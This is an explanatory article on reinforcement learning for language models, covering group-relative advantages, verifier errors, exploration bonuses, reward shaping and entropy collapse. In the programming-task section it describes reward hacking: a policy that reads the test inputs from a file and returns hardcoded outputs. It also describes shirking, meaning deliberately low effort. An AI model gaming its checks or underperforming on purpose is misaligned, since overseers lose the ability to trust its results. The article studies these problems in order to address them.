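# Rewarding exploration in reinforcement learning when the reward signal is noisy or can be gamed

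## The learning agent, the overseer and the reward

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by scoring its attempts at a task and using an algorithm to adjust it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Researchers developed the method on board games, video games and simulated robots. It is now also a standard stage in making large language models, where developers use it to improve mathematical reasoning, programming and the ability to follow instructions.

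Reinforcement learning has two weak points. An agent can only learn from what it has tried, so someone has to get it to try actions with uncertain results. The reward signal also contains errors, and the agent can learn to exploit some of them. A reward that addresses one problem can easily make the other worse.

The overseer is the person, team or program that sets and delivers the reward. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, expressed as probabilities. A language model's policy assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, sampled from the policy. The verifier is the program or model that checks a rollout and scores it.

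### How a reward changes a policy

Training tries to raise the average reward of the policy's rollouts. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, write this objective as

J(θ) = E[R(τ)],

where θ stands for the policy's adjustable weights, τ for a rollout and R(τ) for its reward. Nobody can compute the average exactly, since the number of possible texts is astronomical. But the gradient, the direction in which to move the weights, has a convenient form:

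∇J(θ) = E[R(τ) ∇ log p(τ)],

with p(τ) the probability of the rollout under the current policy. The right-hand side is an average over rollouts that the policy itself produces, so a trainer can estimate it by sampling. In words: take an attempt, score it, and shift the weights so that the attempt becomes more probable, in proportion to the score. The behaviour of the outside world (a compiler, say) drops out of the formula because the weights do not affect it.

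For example, suppose a policy chooses method B with probability p and method A otherwise, B earns 1 and A earns 0, and a single weight sets p through the usual logistic curve. The gradient of expected reward with respect to that weight is p(1 − p), which is 0.09 at p = 0.1 and about 0.001 at p = 0.001. B earns the same reward in both cases, but the policy learns about ninety times more slowly at p = 0.001 because it rarely tries B.

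Raw rewards are a noisy signal, because a score of 1 carries little information if every attempt at that task scores 1. Trainers therefore subtract a baseline, an estimate of the reward the policy typically earns on the task. The difference is called the advantage, and it measures how much better or worse an attempt did than usual. Subtracting a constant baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because probabilities sum to one and the average of ∇ log p is therefore zero.

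### Comparing attempts within a group

Older methods trained a second network, often about as large as the policy, to supply the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), did away with it. GRPO samples a group of G attempts at the same task and compares each with the others:

A_i = (r_i − mean) / std,

where r_i is the reward of attempt i, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards.

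If two of eight attempts at a problem pass and earn 1 while six fail and earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each pass gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. The advantages sum to zero, and the update makes the passing attempts more likely and the failing ones less likely. This calculation follows *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), which divides by the group size when computing the standard deviation. Software that divides by seven instead of eight gives +1.62 and −0.54. If only one of the eight attempts had passed, its advantage would have been +2.65, so a rarer success gets more weight.

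When only the final result is rewarded, every token in a rollout receives the same advantage, so one wrong line in a program lowers the probability of all its lines.

If all eight fail, the mean is 0, so every r_i − mean is 0, and so is every advantage. The advantages are also 0 if all eight pass. *DAPO* (2025), a report on an openly published training system, points out that zero advantages produce a zero policy gradient. The weights may still move a little, because *DeepSeekMath* adds a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model, but that movement carries no information about the task.

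If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, a group of G attempts contains both successes and failures with probability 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G. The columns below use group sizes of 8, 16 (as in *DAPO*) and 64 (as in *DeepSeekMath*).

| Success probability | 8 attempts | 16 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 83.2% | 97.2% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1 | 57.0% | 81.5% | 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 14.9% | 47.4% |
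| 0.001 | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

One response is to keep sampling until the group contains both successes and failures. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates that this takes about 10.11 attempts on average when the success rate is 10%. By the same arithmetic, it takes about a thousand at 0.1%, and at zero the sampling never ends. *DAPO* oversamples and discards the tasks on which every attempt passed or every attempt failed. When its developers added this to their other changes, the score on a mathematics competition rose from 42 to 50. This makes better use of computing time, but it doesn't help the policy learn the discarded tasks it could not solve.

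### When the right attempt never comes

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested the extreme case, in which the model never earns a reward. The task was to find a path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to a given tip, with ten branches of ten nodes each, and their small 1.5-billion-parameter model never produced a correct one. Plain group-relative training failed, as expected. So did three methods that should have helped: one that assigns credit step by step, one that scores progress using a second model, and one that encourages variety among the attempts. All four worked on a smaller graph, where the model began with a success rate of about 20%.

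The step-by-step scores failed because they come from letting the policy continue from each step and counting successes. If no continuation ever succeeds, every step scores zero. When Prakash and Buvanesh added a stronger helper model that could sometimes finish the path, some steps received non-zero scores, but the policy degenerated into repeating characters.

Mixing in easier graphs, with five branches of five nodes, did work without changing the algorithm. Some easier graphs did not help. With two-branch graphs in the mix, the model learned to look down two branches and stop, and with very short paths it learned a simple lookup. The model could not learn the hard task directly from reward, but rewarding it on a suitable related task changed its policy enough that it began to produce correct attempts at the hard one. This result comes from one small model on one artificial task, though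 the zero in the formula does not depend on either.

The other solution is a finer score. In programming, a verifier can reward the fraction of tests a program passes, instead of giving 1 only when it passes every test. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) used the fractional reward as a warm-up on problems where no attempt had ever passed every test. The share of attempts that passed every test stayed below 1% during the warm-up, but that was enough for the model to then learn from the all-or-nothing reward.

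A flat zero can also occur when the policy is right but the verifier can't read its answer. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's guide to failed training runs, Verma (2026) advises checking the code that extracts the answer as well as the variation within groups.

### The score and what it stands for

The reward r_i used so far is the observed reward, the number that reaches the training algorithm. The intended reward is the score the designer would give with full knowledge of what the agent did, and GRPO has no access to it.

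How the gap arises depends on where the observed reward comes from. Some rewards come from a reward model, a network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, such a model learns only from differences between scores, so its output estimates which text a person would prefer, and people can prefer a wrong answer. Other rewards come from rules. Gupta and Joshi's *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier error, gives the example of a text-matching checker that treats "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. Such a checker can refuse reward to a correct attempt, which is called a false negative. A false positive is a reward given to an incorrect attempt.

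Tests of code often err by accepting wrong solutions. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which an automated attacker searched for patches that were known to be wrong but still passed the tests for real software bugs. It found one for 28.5% of the sampled tasks. This figure measures what a determined search can find, and is weaker evidence of how often an ordinary policy would happen on such a patch. Gupta and Joshi also warn that what counts as a false positive depends on the designer's goal. A correct answer reached by a faulty argument is a false positive if the designer wants sound reasoning, but not if the designer wants only the answer.

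### Three attempts at one programming task

Suppose the task is to write a function that finds the longest passage occurring at least twice in a long string. The program is run on ten unit tests (automatic checks, each with an input and an expected output) and receives a reward of 1 if it passes all ten and 0 otherwise. The obvious method compares every pair of positions and is too slow for the largest test.

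One rollout tries an unusual method, sorting all the endings of the string alphabetically and comparing neighbours. The method is fast and, done properly, correct, but a bug cuts the last character off every answer, so the program fails. This rollout is an example of exploration, which means trying actions whose value is uncertain in a way that can improve later choices.

Another rollout, a stub function that returns an empty string for any input, also fails. This is incompetence if the stub was the best the policy could do, but shirking if the policy was capable of a serious attempt. Shirking means putting in less effort or search than the agent is capable of, so that the failure teaches little.

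In another rollout, the agent finds the ten test inputs in a file and writes code that returns the ten expected outputs from a list. The code passes the tests but would fail on an eleventh input. This is gaming, or reward hacking, which means gaining observed reward by means that do not serve the intended reward. Reward hacking also has several formal definitions.

If these are in a group of eight with five more stubs, the listed answers get an advantage of +2.65, while the sorting program and every stub get −0.38. The update therefore makes the cheat more likely and penalizes the sorting program, the best idea in the group, exactly as much as the empty function. Without the cheat, all the advantages are zero, so the sorting program still gains nothing.

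Scoring by the fraction of tests passed does not necessarily help. Suppose one of the ten inputs contains no repetition, so the correct output is an empty string. The stub passes that test, and so does the sorting program, because removing a character from an empty string leaves it empty. Both score 0.1. With a different bug, the sorting program might have passed nine of the ten tests, so fractional scores can distinguish a failed attempt from no attempt, but only for some bugs.

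### The economists' version of the problem

Economists have long studied a similar situation between people using the principal–agent model, in which a principal, such as an employer, hires an agent to act on the principal's behalf. *Contracting With a Reinforcement Learning Agent by Playing Trick or Treat* (2024) describes the simplest version, in which the agent takes a costly action, the outcome depends on both the action and chance, and the principal sees only the outcome. Payment can therefore depend on the outcome but not on the action.

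Suppose a principal hires an agent whose careful work costs the agent 1 and succeeds 60% of the time, while careless work costs nothing and succeeds 20% of the time. Under a flat wage, the agent works carelessly. With a bonus w for success, careful work is worth 0.6w − 1 to the agent and careless work is worth 0.2w, so the bonus must be at least 2.5 to make careful work worthwhile. Even then, the principal sometimes rewards luck and sometimes withholds the bonus from a careful agent. The agent nets 0.5 on average at that bonus, so if another employer offers 0.8, the principal must pay more or lose the agent. Contracts for experimentation are even harder to design because careful experiments often fail.

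In training, the overseer is the principal and the policy is the agent. The hidden action is how the policy produced the rollout, including how hard it searched and whether the code is general. The test results are the noisy outcome, and the observed reward is the payment. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, 2018) draws a related parallel between reward functions and contracts, which both leave out much of what people value.

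The agent's actions are "hidden" mainly because reading them takes so much effort. An employer often cannot watch the work at all, whereas an overseer usually has the whole text of the rollout. *DAPO* scores sixteen attempts at each of 512 tasks per sampling round, or 8,192 rollouts, some of them up to 20,480 tokens long. An overseer can read a few of these, but not all of them.

### Where the comparison breaks down

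The largest difference is that a worker consumes a wage, while a reward alters the agent. Under GRPO, adding 10 to every reward in a group or doubling every reward leaves the advantages unchanged, though a worker would notice either change in pay. Only the ranking of the rewards and the relative distances between them matter. Giving a reward of 1 also takes nothing from the overseer, whereas in *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which builds contracts into a multi-step decision problem, the payment comes out of the principal's own return. Theorems about the cheapest contract that gets the work done are therefore of little use to the overseer. Results about which observations a payment should depend on are more likely to apply.

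The policy also has no outside option like the 0.8 from the rival employer, so the overseer does not have to keep the average reward above any minimum.

A policy has no reason to avoid effort unless the reward penalizes it, as rewards do more often than one might expect. *DAPO* gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, then subtracts a length penalty that grows from 0 at 16,384 tokens to 1 at 20,480. At 18,432 tokens the penalty is 0.5. Continuing from 16,384 tokens to that point therefore raises expected reward only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 25 percentage points. The developers reasonably wanted to discourage rambling, but the same rule teaches a policy to give up on a hard problem when that extra work would have raised its chance of success by 20 points.

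Finally, a policy may not be a best responder, meaning one that chooses whatever earns the most under the rules. *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* assumes that both players maximise their long-term payoffs and that the agent sees the contract before acting. But a policy in training often has no description of the reward rule and learns about it only from the scores of its own attempts. So a loophole or an excellent solution may go unused for thousands of updates until a rollout happens to find it, and then spread quickly.

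Training raises and lowers the probability of things the policy has already done; it does not install a reward function in the policy. On the ten-branch graph, the reward was correct from the start, but the policy learned nothing from it. The well-known contrast between economics and AI in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) therefore looks too neat. The paper says that economists' agents are people with desires of their own, whereas misalignment in AI comes entirely from the designer's inability to convey the right reward, and that a designer who had the correct reward function could program it in.

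## Rewarding exploration for the information it brings

In the programming example, the sorting program with one bug earned no more reward than an empty function, though it was much closer to a solution. One remedy is an exploration bonus, extra reward for novelty, surprise, diversity or information. Researchers have tried such bonuses since at least 1991, mostly in games and simulated robots, and their agents have repeatedly collected the bonus without learning anything useful. Before deciding how to reward exploration, a designer needs some idea of how useful it is.

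One good measure is the value of information, which is how much better the agent can do later because of what it has learned. A failed attempt can have a much higher value of information than a routine success, which may teach the agent nothing useful.

### Learning as a decision problem

Reinforcement learning usually models a task as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, the available actions, the probability that each action leads to each next state, the rewards, and a discount factor γ, which weights a reward t steps in the future by γ^t. An agent that knew its MDP could work out the best policy without exploring, but a learning agent does not know which MDP it is in.

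*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) makes this ignorance part of the problem. It uses the Bayes-adaptive MDP (BAMDP), a construction from the 1950s whose state combines the physical state s with the history h of everything the agent has seen and done. The agent starts with a prior, meaning a probability for each MDP it might be in, and updates these probabilities as h grows. A learning algorithm is then a policy in this larger problem, since it uses everything seen so far to choose the next action. The best algorithm for a given prior explores when the expected gain in reward exceeds the reward given up by exploring.

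Write V*(s, h) for the expected discounted reward of this best algorithm from state s with history h, and h₀ for the history at the start, before the agent has learned anything. Lidayan and colleagues split V*(s, h) into two parts that add up to it:

value of opportunity = V*(s, h₀)

value of information = V*(s, h) − V*(s, h₀)

The value of opportunity depends on where the agent is, so it is high a few steps from a known goal and low on an icy cliff edge. The value of information depends on what the agent has learned. Searching an empty part of a maze increases this value because the agent then only has to search the rest. Watching television doesn't increase it unless the programmes help the agent earn more reward.

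### The caterpillar's choice

In their worked example, a caterpillar hatches on a weed, where eating gives a reward of 21 per step. A neighbouring bush gives 150 per step with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise. Crawling from one plant to the other gives a reward of −5. The discount factor is 0.95, so a constant reward of x per step is worth x / (1 − 0.95), or 20x.

Staying on the weed forever is worth 20 × 21 = 420. If the caterpillar goes to the bush and finds food, eating there forever is worth 20 × 150 = 3,000. If it finds none, it gets nothing for that step, crawls back for a reward of −5 and eats the weed from then on, which is worth 0 − 0.95 × 5 + 0.95² × 420 ≈ 374. The chance of finding food is 0.1, so the average value once it reaches the bush is 0.1 × 3,000 + 0.9 × 374 ≈ 637. Crawling there has a reward of −5 and delays the later rewards by a step, so going to the bush is worth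 −5 + 0.95 × 637 ≈ 600. That is more than 420, so the caterpillar should go, even though it has a 90% chance of finding nothing.

Going to the bush and staying there whatever the agent finds would be worth only 280. The other 320 comes from being able to turn back. Exploring is also worthwhile only if future rewards count for enough. At γ = 0.8, staying put is worth 105 and exploring about 100.5, so the best algorithm never looks at the bush.

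As defined, the value of information can be negative even when the caterpillar was right to explore. At the bush, before the first bite, the caterpillar's position is worth 637. Finding food raises this to 3,000, so the information is worth 2,363. Finding none lowers it to 394, the value of crawling back at once, so the information is worth −243. The average over the two cases, weighted by their probabilities, is only about +18, because the 637 already includes the prospect of taking one bite and finding out. A designer who rewarded the caterpillar with the value of information after each trip would therefore penalize it nine times out of ten for a trip it was right to make. It is safer to reward the caterpillar for looking, whether or not it finds food.

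Standard learning algorithms tend to miss the value of turning back. Lidayan and colleagues describe an idealised model of policy-gradient methods (the family that includes GRPO) and of methods that learn action values. The modelled algorithm always follows the best fixed plan under its current beliefs and ignores that it will revise the plan later. For the caterpillar, the fixed plans are worth 420 (eat the weed), 280 (move to the bush) and −100 (crawl back and forth). The algorithm picks the weed and never learns about the bush, even with a perfectly accurate prior. Real algorithms avoid this only because they choose some actions at random, or because a designer has added a bonus.

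### What the usual bonuses measure

Planning over all possible histories is intractable in realistic problems, so the bonuses in use are stand-ins that a computer can calculate.

The simplest method rewards the agent for reaching states it has rarely visited. It counts the visits to each state and adds a bonus that shrinks with the count N, commonly in proportion to 1/√N, so the hundredth visit earns a tenth as much as the first. In large problems, where an agent hardly ever sees exactly the same state twice, similar states share a count. This works when most unfamiliar states are worth knowing about. It fails in Lidayan and colleagues' example of a television with infinitely many useless channels, because the agent can keep earning bonuses by switching to new ones.

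An entropy bonus rewards an agent for randomness in its own choice of actions. The entropy of a policy's action probabilities, −Σ p log p, is zero if the policy always takes the same action and highest if all actions are equally likely. The bonus can keep an agent from settling too early on a mediocre policy, and trainers of language models also use versions of it. However, it does not depend on whether the agent learns anything from its actions, and it does not fall once the agent has nothing left to learn. If the bonus is too large, the agent also acts too randomly to reach interesting states. A robot might even overextend its joints because the bonus for varied actions outweighs the penalty for damage.

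Information gain, the fall in the entropy of the agent's beliefs about its environment, comes closer because it rewards an observation only if those beliefs become more definite. The caterpillar starts with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, which have an entropy of about 0.47 bits, and one bite at the bush removes all of it. But information gain measures how much the agent learns, whether or not the knowledge is useful. If the good bush offered 15 per step instead of 150, the bite would still bring 0.47 bits, although neither result would give the caterpillar a reason to leave a weed worth 21.

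The fourth bonus, prediction error, is often called curiosity. The agent trains a model to predict what it will see after each action, and the bonus is the model's surprise at what actually happens:

bonus = −log p(next observation | current observation, action)

The model should predict badly where the agent has spent little time. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on this bonus alone in 54 simulated environments. They computed the bonus as the squared error in predicting a compressed version of the image. The better of their two main versions collected more game points than a random agent in 75% of the Atari games. In Super Mario Bros., a curious agent discovered 11 levels. Two curious agents playing Pong against each other kept up such long rallies that the game's emulator broke.

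These results are impressive, but they are partly due to how the games were designed. Burda and colleagues point out that game designers usually make new sights coincide with progress, and that dying sends the player back to a familiar start. In a few games, the curious agent did worse than the random one.

A maze of nine rooms with a reward only in the last room was a more useful test for an overseer. Agents trained on that reward alone never found it, so their reward stayed at zero, as the language model's had on the ten-branch graph. With a curiosity bonus, they typically learned to reach it every time.

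### The noisy television

Prediction error is a poor guide to exploration when the outcome is random. A perfect model of a fair coin gives each side a probability of one half, so every toss has a surprise of log 2, or about 0.69, no matter how many tosses the agent has seen. In general, if surprise is used as the bonus, the average bonus under a perfect model equals the entropy of the outcome. An agent that maximises this bonus will look for the most random thing in its surroundings and stay there.

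The standard example is a television that shows random pictures. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) instead uses leaves moving in a breeze, and notes that visit counts have the same weakness, presumably because each arrangement of leaves counts as a new state. Burda and colleagues put a television in their maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. The television drastically slowed learning, although some agents reached the goal consistently after long training.

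One fix is to predict only those features of the scene that the agent's actions can affect, so the agent ignores moving leaves. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) recounts in its history of the problem that a television with a remote control still distracts the agent, because the agent causes each change of picture. Another fix, random network distillation, trains one network to imitate the output of a second, fixed, random network on the current picture. The error is high for unfamiliar pictures and falls with repetition, whatever caused them. The agent therefore soon loses interest in a television that shuffles a few preset pictures, but not in one that keeps showing new ones. The method can also miss a new event that happens between two familiar-looking scenes.

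A third approach rewards improvement in prediction instead of prediction error. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) tests this idea on a grid of 900 cells. In half of them, each visit produces a new random pattern of 200 binary pixels. The best possible prediction is 0.5 for every pixel, which leaves an error of √200 × 0.5 ≈ 7.07 on every visit. A bonus equal to the error therefore never reaches zero in these cells, whereas a bonus for improvement does once the model has learned to predict 0.5. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) also separates what can be learned from what is random. It gives the model a representation, formed after the event, of the part of the outcome that nobody could have predicted, so the remaining error comes from what the agent can still learn.

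Removing the noise solves only part of the problem. A television that repeated the same eight-hour recording would be perfectly learnable, so an agent rewarded for improving its predictions could spend a long time memorising it without improving its chances in the maze.

### A bonus that cancels out

Some bonuses signal opportunity instead of information, such as a reward for a robot that gets closer to a goal. These can fail even more simply, because an agent can collect the bonus repeatedly without reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a simulated cyclist to balance and then ride to a goal. In early experiments they rewarded riding towards the goal and did not penalise riding away from it. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

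Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate this with a row of four positions and a goal beyond the last. Each move gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives 100, without discounting. Suppose the designer adds 3 for every move towards the goal. A step forward now gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so each trip forward and back gains 1. Another trip always increases the total, so an agent that maximises its total reward never reaches the goal.

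The solution in Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, is to charge for the way back. The designer assigns each state s a number φ(s), its potential, which estimates how promising the state is. A move from s to s' then earns the extra reward

F = γφ(s') − φ(s).

In Klassen's example, the four potentials are 0, 3, 6 and 9. A step forward still adds 3 to the reward, but a step back subtracts 3. A trip forward and back now lowers the total reward by 2, the same as without the bonus.

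The general proof adds up the extra rewards along a path s₀, s₁, …, s_N, discounting each one:

[γφ(s₁) − φ(s₀)] + γ[γφ(s₂) − φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(N−1)[γφ(s_N) − φ(s_(N−1))]

The first bracket contains +γφ(s₁) and the second, once multiplied out, contains −γφ(s₁). Every intermediate potential cancels in the same way, and what remains is

γ^N φ(s_N) − φ(s₀).

The first term shrinks to zero if the task never ends, γ is below 1, and the potential is bounded. The second depends only on the starting state, which the agent did not choose. Every policy's expected total therefore changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved that any bonus on state transitions that does not have this form changes the best policy in at least one task.

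When episodes end, the potential of the final state can change which ending the agent learns to prefer. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two possible endings, one with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, the other with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Starting from a state of potential zero and with γ = 1, the agent gets 1,000 for the first and 110 for the second, so it learns to prefer the ending with no reward. Setting the potential to zero wherever an episode stops, including when time runs out, fixes this by taking back whatever potential the agent has accumulated.

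All of this holds even if the potential is inaccurate. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) can therefore take potentials from a model that interprets images, whose mistakes may slow learning but cannot change which policy is best. Accuracy still affects how quickly the agent learns. If φ(s) were the true value of each state under the best policy, the agent could choose the best action from the immediate shaped reward alone, without looking ahead.

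The benefit varies a lot in practice. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for some common algorithms, the shaping has the same effect as starting the agent with higher or lower estimates of its actions' value. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that the shaping's usefulness depends on the agent's initial estimates. In a test with a simulated humanoid robot, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found only a marginal gain in learning speed, though the results were less sensitive to the size of the bonus.

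The cancellation also limits how much shaping can help group-relative training of language models. With γ = 1 and zero potential at the end, the extra rewards in every attempt at a task add up to the same number, −φ(s₀). If GRPO scores each attempt by its total reward, subtracting the group's mean removes that number. A group of eight failed attempts therefore still gets advantages of zero. Shaping can help only if the algorithm uses the rewards from individual steps.

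### Potentials over the whole training history

A potential that depends only on the physical state cannot express what the agent has learned. An unexplored room and the same room after a hundred visits would have the same φ. Lidayan and colleagues therefore let the potential depend on the entire history of training:

F = γφ(h_t) − φ(h_(t−1))

The potential could be the number of different states visited so far, or how certain the agent's beliefs are. If it is certainty and γ = 1, the bonus is exactly the information gain. The same telescoping sum, taken over the agent's whole life, shows that the bonus doesn't change which learning algorithm is best. As in the 1999 theorem, only bonuses of this form are guaranteed to preserve the best algorithm in every problem.

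This result directly suits meta-learning, where an outer algorithm trains an inner agent to be a good learner and judges it by its whole lifetime. Ordinary training compares policies by what they earn in one episode. For an episode of N steps that begins at training step t, the shaped total is

base reward − φ(h_t) + γ^N φ(h_(t+N)).

The last term depends on what the agent does during the episode, so a policy can gain extra reward by ending the episode with a high potential. Suppose the potential φ is the latest prediction error. It rises when the agent turns to the noisy television and falls when the agent looks away, so the agent can collect extra reward in every episode by ending it facing the television.

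Setting the final potential to zero would block this, and some methods do something similar. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) explains that the earlier conversion methods subtract all of the agent's accumulated bonuses at the last step of an episode. Lidayan and colleagues object that knowledge does not become worthless when an episode ends. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists several of these alternatives, so the choice between them is still open. In its grid-world tests, uncorrected bonuses led agents to worse policies.

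Their solution is a potential that never falls and has an upper limit, so it can rise by only a finite amount over all of training. For any small number ε, there is a point in training after which the remaining rises total less than ε, so no policy can gain more than ε from them. From then on, the policy with the highest shaped reward is within ε of the best policy for the base reward. A potential with no limit, such as a count of channels watched, could rise forever, and one that could fall would let the agent lower it and raise it again, as with the television. The theorem does not establish when the remaining rises become that small, and until then the bonus may pull the agent away from the best policy, as it is meant to do.

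### Levers, bandits and a car

The simplest of their tests has 100 levers, one of which earns 10 per pull. The potential is the number of different levers tried, and γ is 0.9. After 40 levers, the bonus for trying a new one is 0.9 × 41 − 40 = −3.1, which is 0.9 more than the 0.9 × 40 − 40 = −4 for pulling an old one. The higher count then lowers the bonus by 0.1 on every later pull, a discounted total of 0.9, so the bonus would give a perfectly far-sighted agent no reason to prefer either lever. An ordinary learning agent credits the immediate difference to the lever. In the experiment, it tried more levers than an agent without a bonus and still settled on the right one. Once it has tried all 100, the bonus is −10 for every pull.

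For comparison, another agent received a bonus of ten times the entropy of its last ten pulls. Pulling the right lever every time earns 10 per pull. Pulling a useless lever one time in ten lowers the average lever reward to 9 but adds a bonus of about 3.3 per pull, using natural logarithms. So the agent kept switching between the right lever and useless ones.

The bandit experiment had two arms, one giving a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, in random order. An outer algorithm trained a small network to make the best use of ten pulls. Here the untrained network explored too much, so it needed encouragement to exploit a success. The researchers set the potential to the number of pulls of whichever arm gave a reward first. With this shaping, the network learned a good strategy sooner than without it and still reached the optimal one. When they used the same number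 directly as a bonus, the network never reached the optimal strategy. If the first pull gives a reward, there is a 10% chance that it was the bad arm, and the raw bonus made it worthwhile to keep pulling that arm whatever happened next.

Mountain Car is a standard control problem in which a weak car must rock back and forth in a valley to build up the speed to climb out. Each step carries a penalty of 1, and an episode lasts at most 200 steps. Lidayan and colleagues first tried a bonus of four times the car's distance from the lowest point. The bonus helped the car get higher early in training, but it exceeds the step penalty at any distance above 0.25. The agent learned to avoid the goal, because reaching it ends the episode and stops the bonus.

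They then used the distance as an ordinary potential. This neither helped nor hurt, possibly because the car has to roll back to gain speed, which lowered the potential each time. The version that worked used the greatest distance reached so far in training, smoothed so that one lucky swing did not count in full. This distance cannot fall when the car rolls back, and the width of the track limits it. Agents with this bonus learned to reach the goal sooner and did not learn to avoid it.

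They also rebuilt the noisy television as a row of eight states with a reward at the far end. An agent with a strong prediction-error bonus reliably learned to watch the television. They then replaced the bonus with two potentials. One was for unfamiliar states, and the other was the best accuracy the agent's predictions had reached so far on a fixed set of examples. The new agent found the reward faster than one with no bonus and did not get stuck watching the television. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers set the potential for unfamiliar states by hand and made it highest in the half of the row nearer the reward. All four experiments are small, and they do not show how to design a potential for a task like writing software, where it is hard to define "the furthest the agent has got".

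### When the base reward is wrong

All these guarantees are relative to the base reward. Lidayan and colleagues use "reward hacking" for behaviour that maximises the base reward plus the bonus at the expense of the base reward, and they assume that the base reward is what the designer wants. Their experiments could not have revealed a problem with that assumption, because it holds in Mountain Car and the lever problem.

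In the programming task, the base reward is the observed reward, and the program that lists the ten expected outputs earns all of it. A potential-based bonus preserves the order of policies under that reward, so this program still ties with a correct one and ranks above every honest program that fails a test.

Exploration may even make matters worse, because a bonus that makes the agent search more widely will help it find the file of test inputs sooner, as well as correct programs. Few discoveries have a higher value of information under the observed reward, since an agent that knows about the file can pass every later task that has one, but the discovery has no value under the intended reward.

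## Keeping language models exploring during training

Developers often train language models on verifiable tasks, whose results a program can check, such as mathematics problems with a known answer. This training makes correct attempts more common but also makes attempts more alike. The trained model then solves more problems on its first try than the untrained model does, but sometimes solves fewer when both get hundreds of tries.

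The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.05, pass@1 is 5% and pass@8 is 1 − 0.95^8 ≈ 34%.

### How success narrows the policy

Suppose a policy solves a problem by method A in 50% of its attempts and by method B in 10%, and fails in the other 40%. Both methods earn the same reward, but training reinforces A five times as much because the policy uses it five times as often. If the policy has one adjustable weight for each option and chooses an option with probability proportional to e^weight, a gradient step of size 1 raises A's weight by 0.2 and B's by 0.04. A is then almost six times as likely as B, although B is just as good here and may be the only method that works on some later problem.

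The entropy of the policy's next-token probabilities usually falls as this happens, and a rapid fall is known as entropy collapse. In a search agent that Verma trained, entropy slid from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. The developers of *DAPO* found that the attempts in some groups became nearly identical, which leaves group-relative training with little to compare. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* fits a simple formula to many training runs:

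R = −a e^H + b,

where R is performance on test tasks, H is entropy, and a and b are fitted constants. Performance rises as entropy falls, but it can't exceed b − a, the value at zero entropy. If the formula holds, a run that loses its entropy early also stops improving early.

The narrowing spreads to problems the model has never solved. A group of failures produces no update, but the same weights produce the answers to every problem, so a habit learned on the solved ones carries over. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) compared training runs of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Base with the untrained models, sampling the same number of attempts from each. The training runs solved problems faster at first but ended up solving fewer of their own training problems than the untrained models did. They also produced fewer distinct answers to the problems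 they had not solved.

### New solutions or better odds?

Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training finds new solutions or only makes existing ones more likely. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case for the second view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. In one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. For example, if training raises the success rate on one problem from 0.2 to 0.9 and lowers it on another from 0.02 to 0, average pass@1 rises from 11% to 45%, while average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

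Yue and colleagues found the same crossover in Qwen models of several sizes and in Llama-3.1-8B, and on programming and visual tasks as well as mathematics. On one benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model (the model before reinforcement learning) scored about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version at k = 128. Because a model with hundreds of attempts can guess a numerical answer, they also read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in a school mathematics benchmark. The base model had at least one sound argument for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, did raise pass@k at every k they tested.

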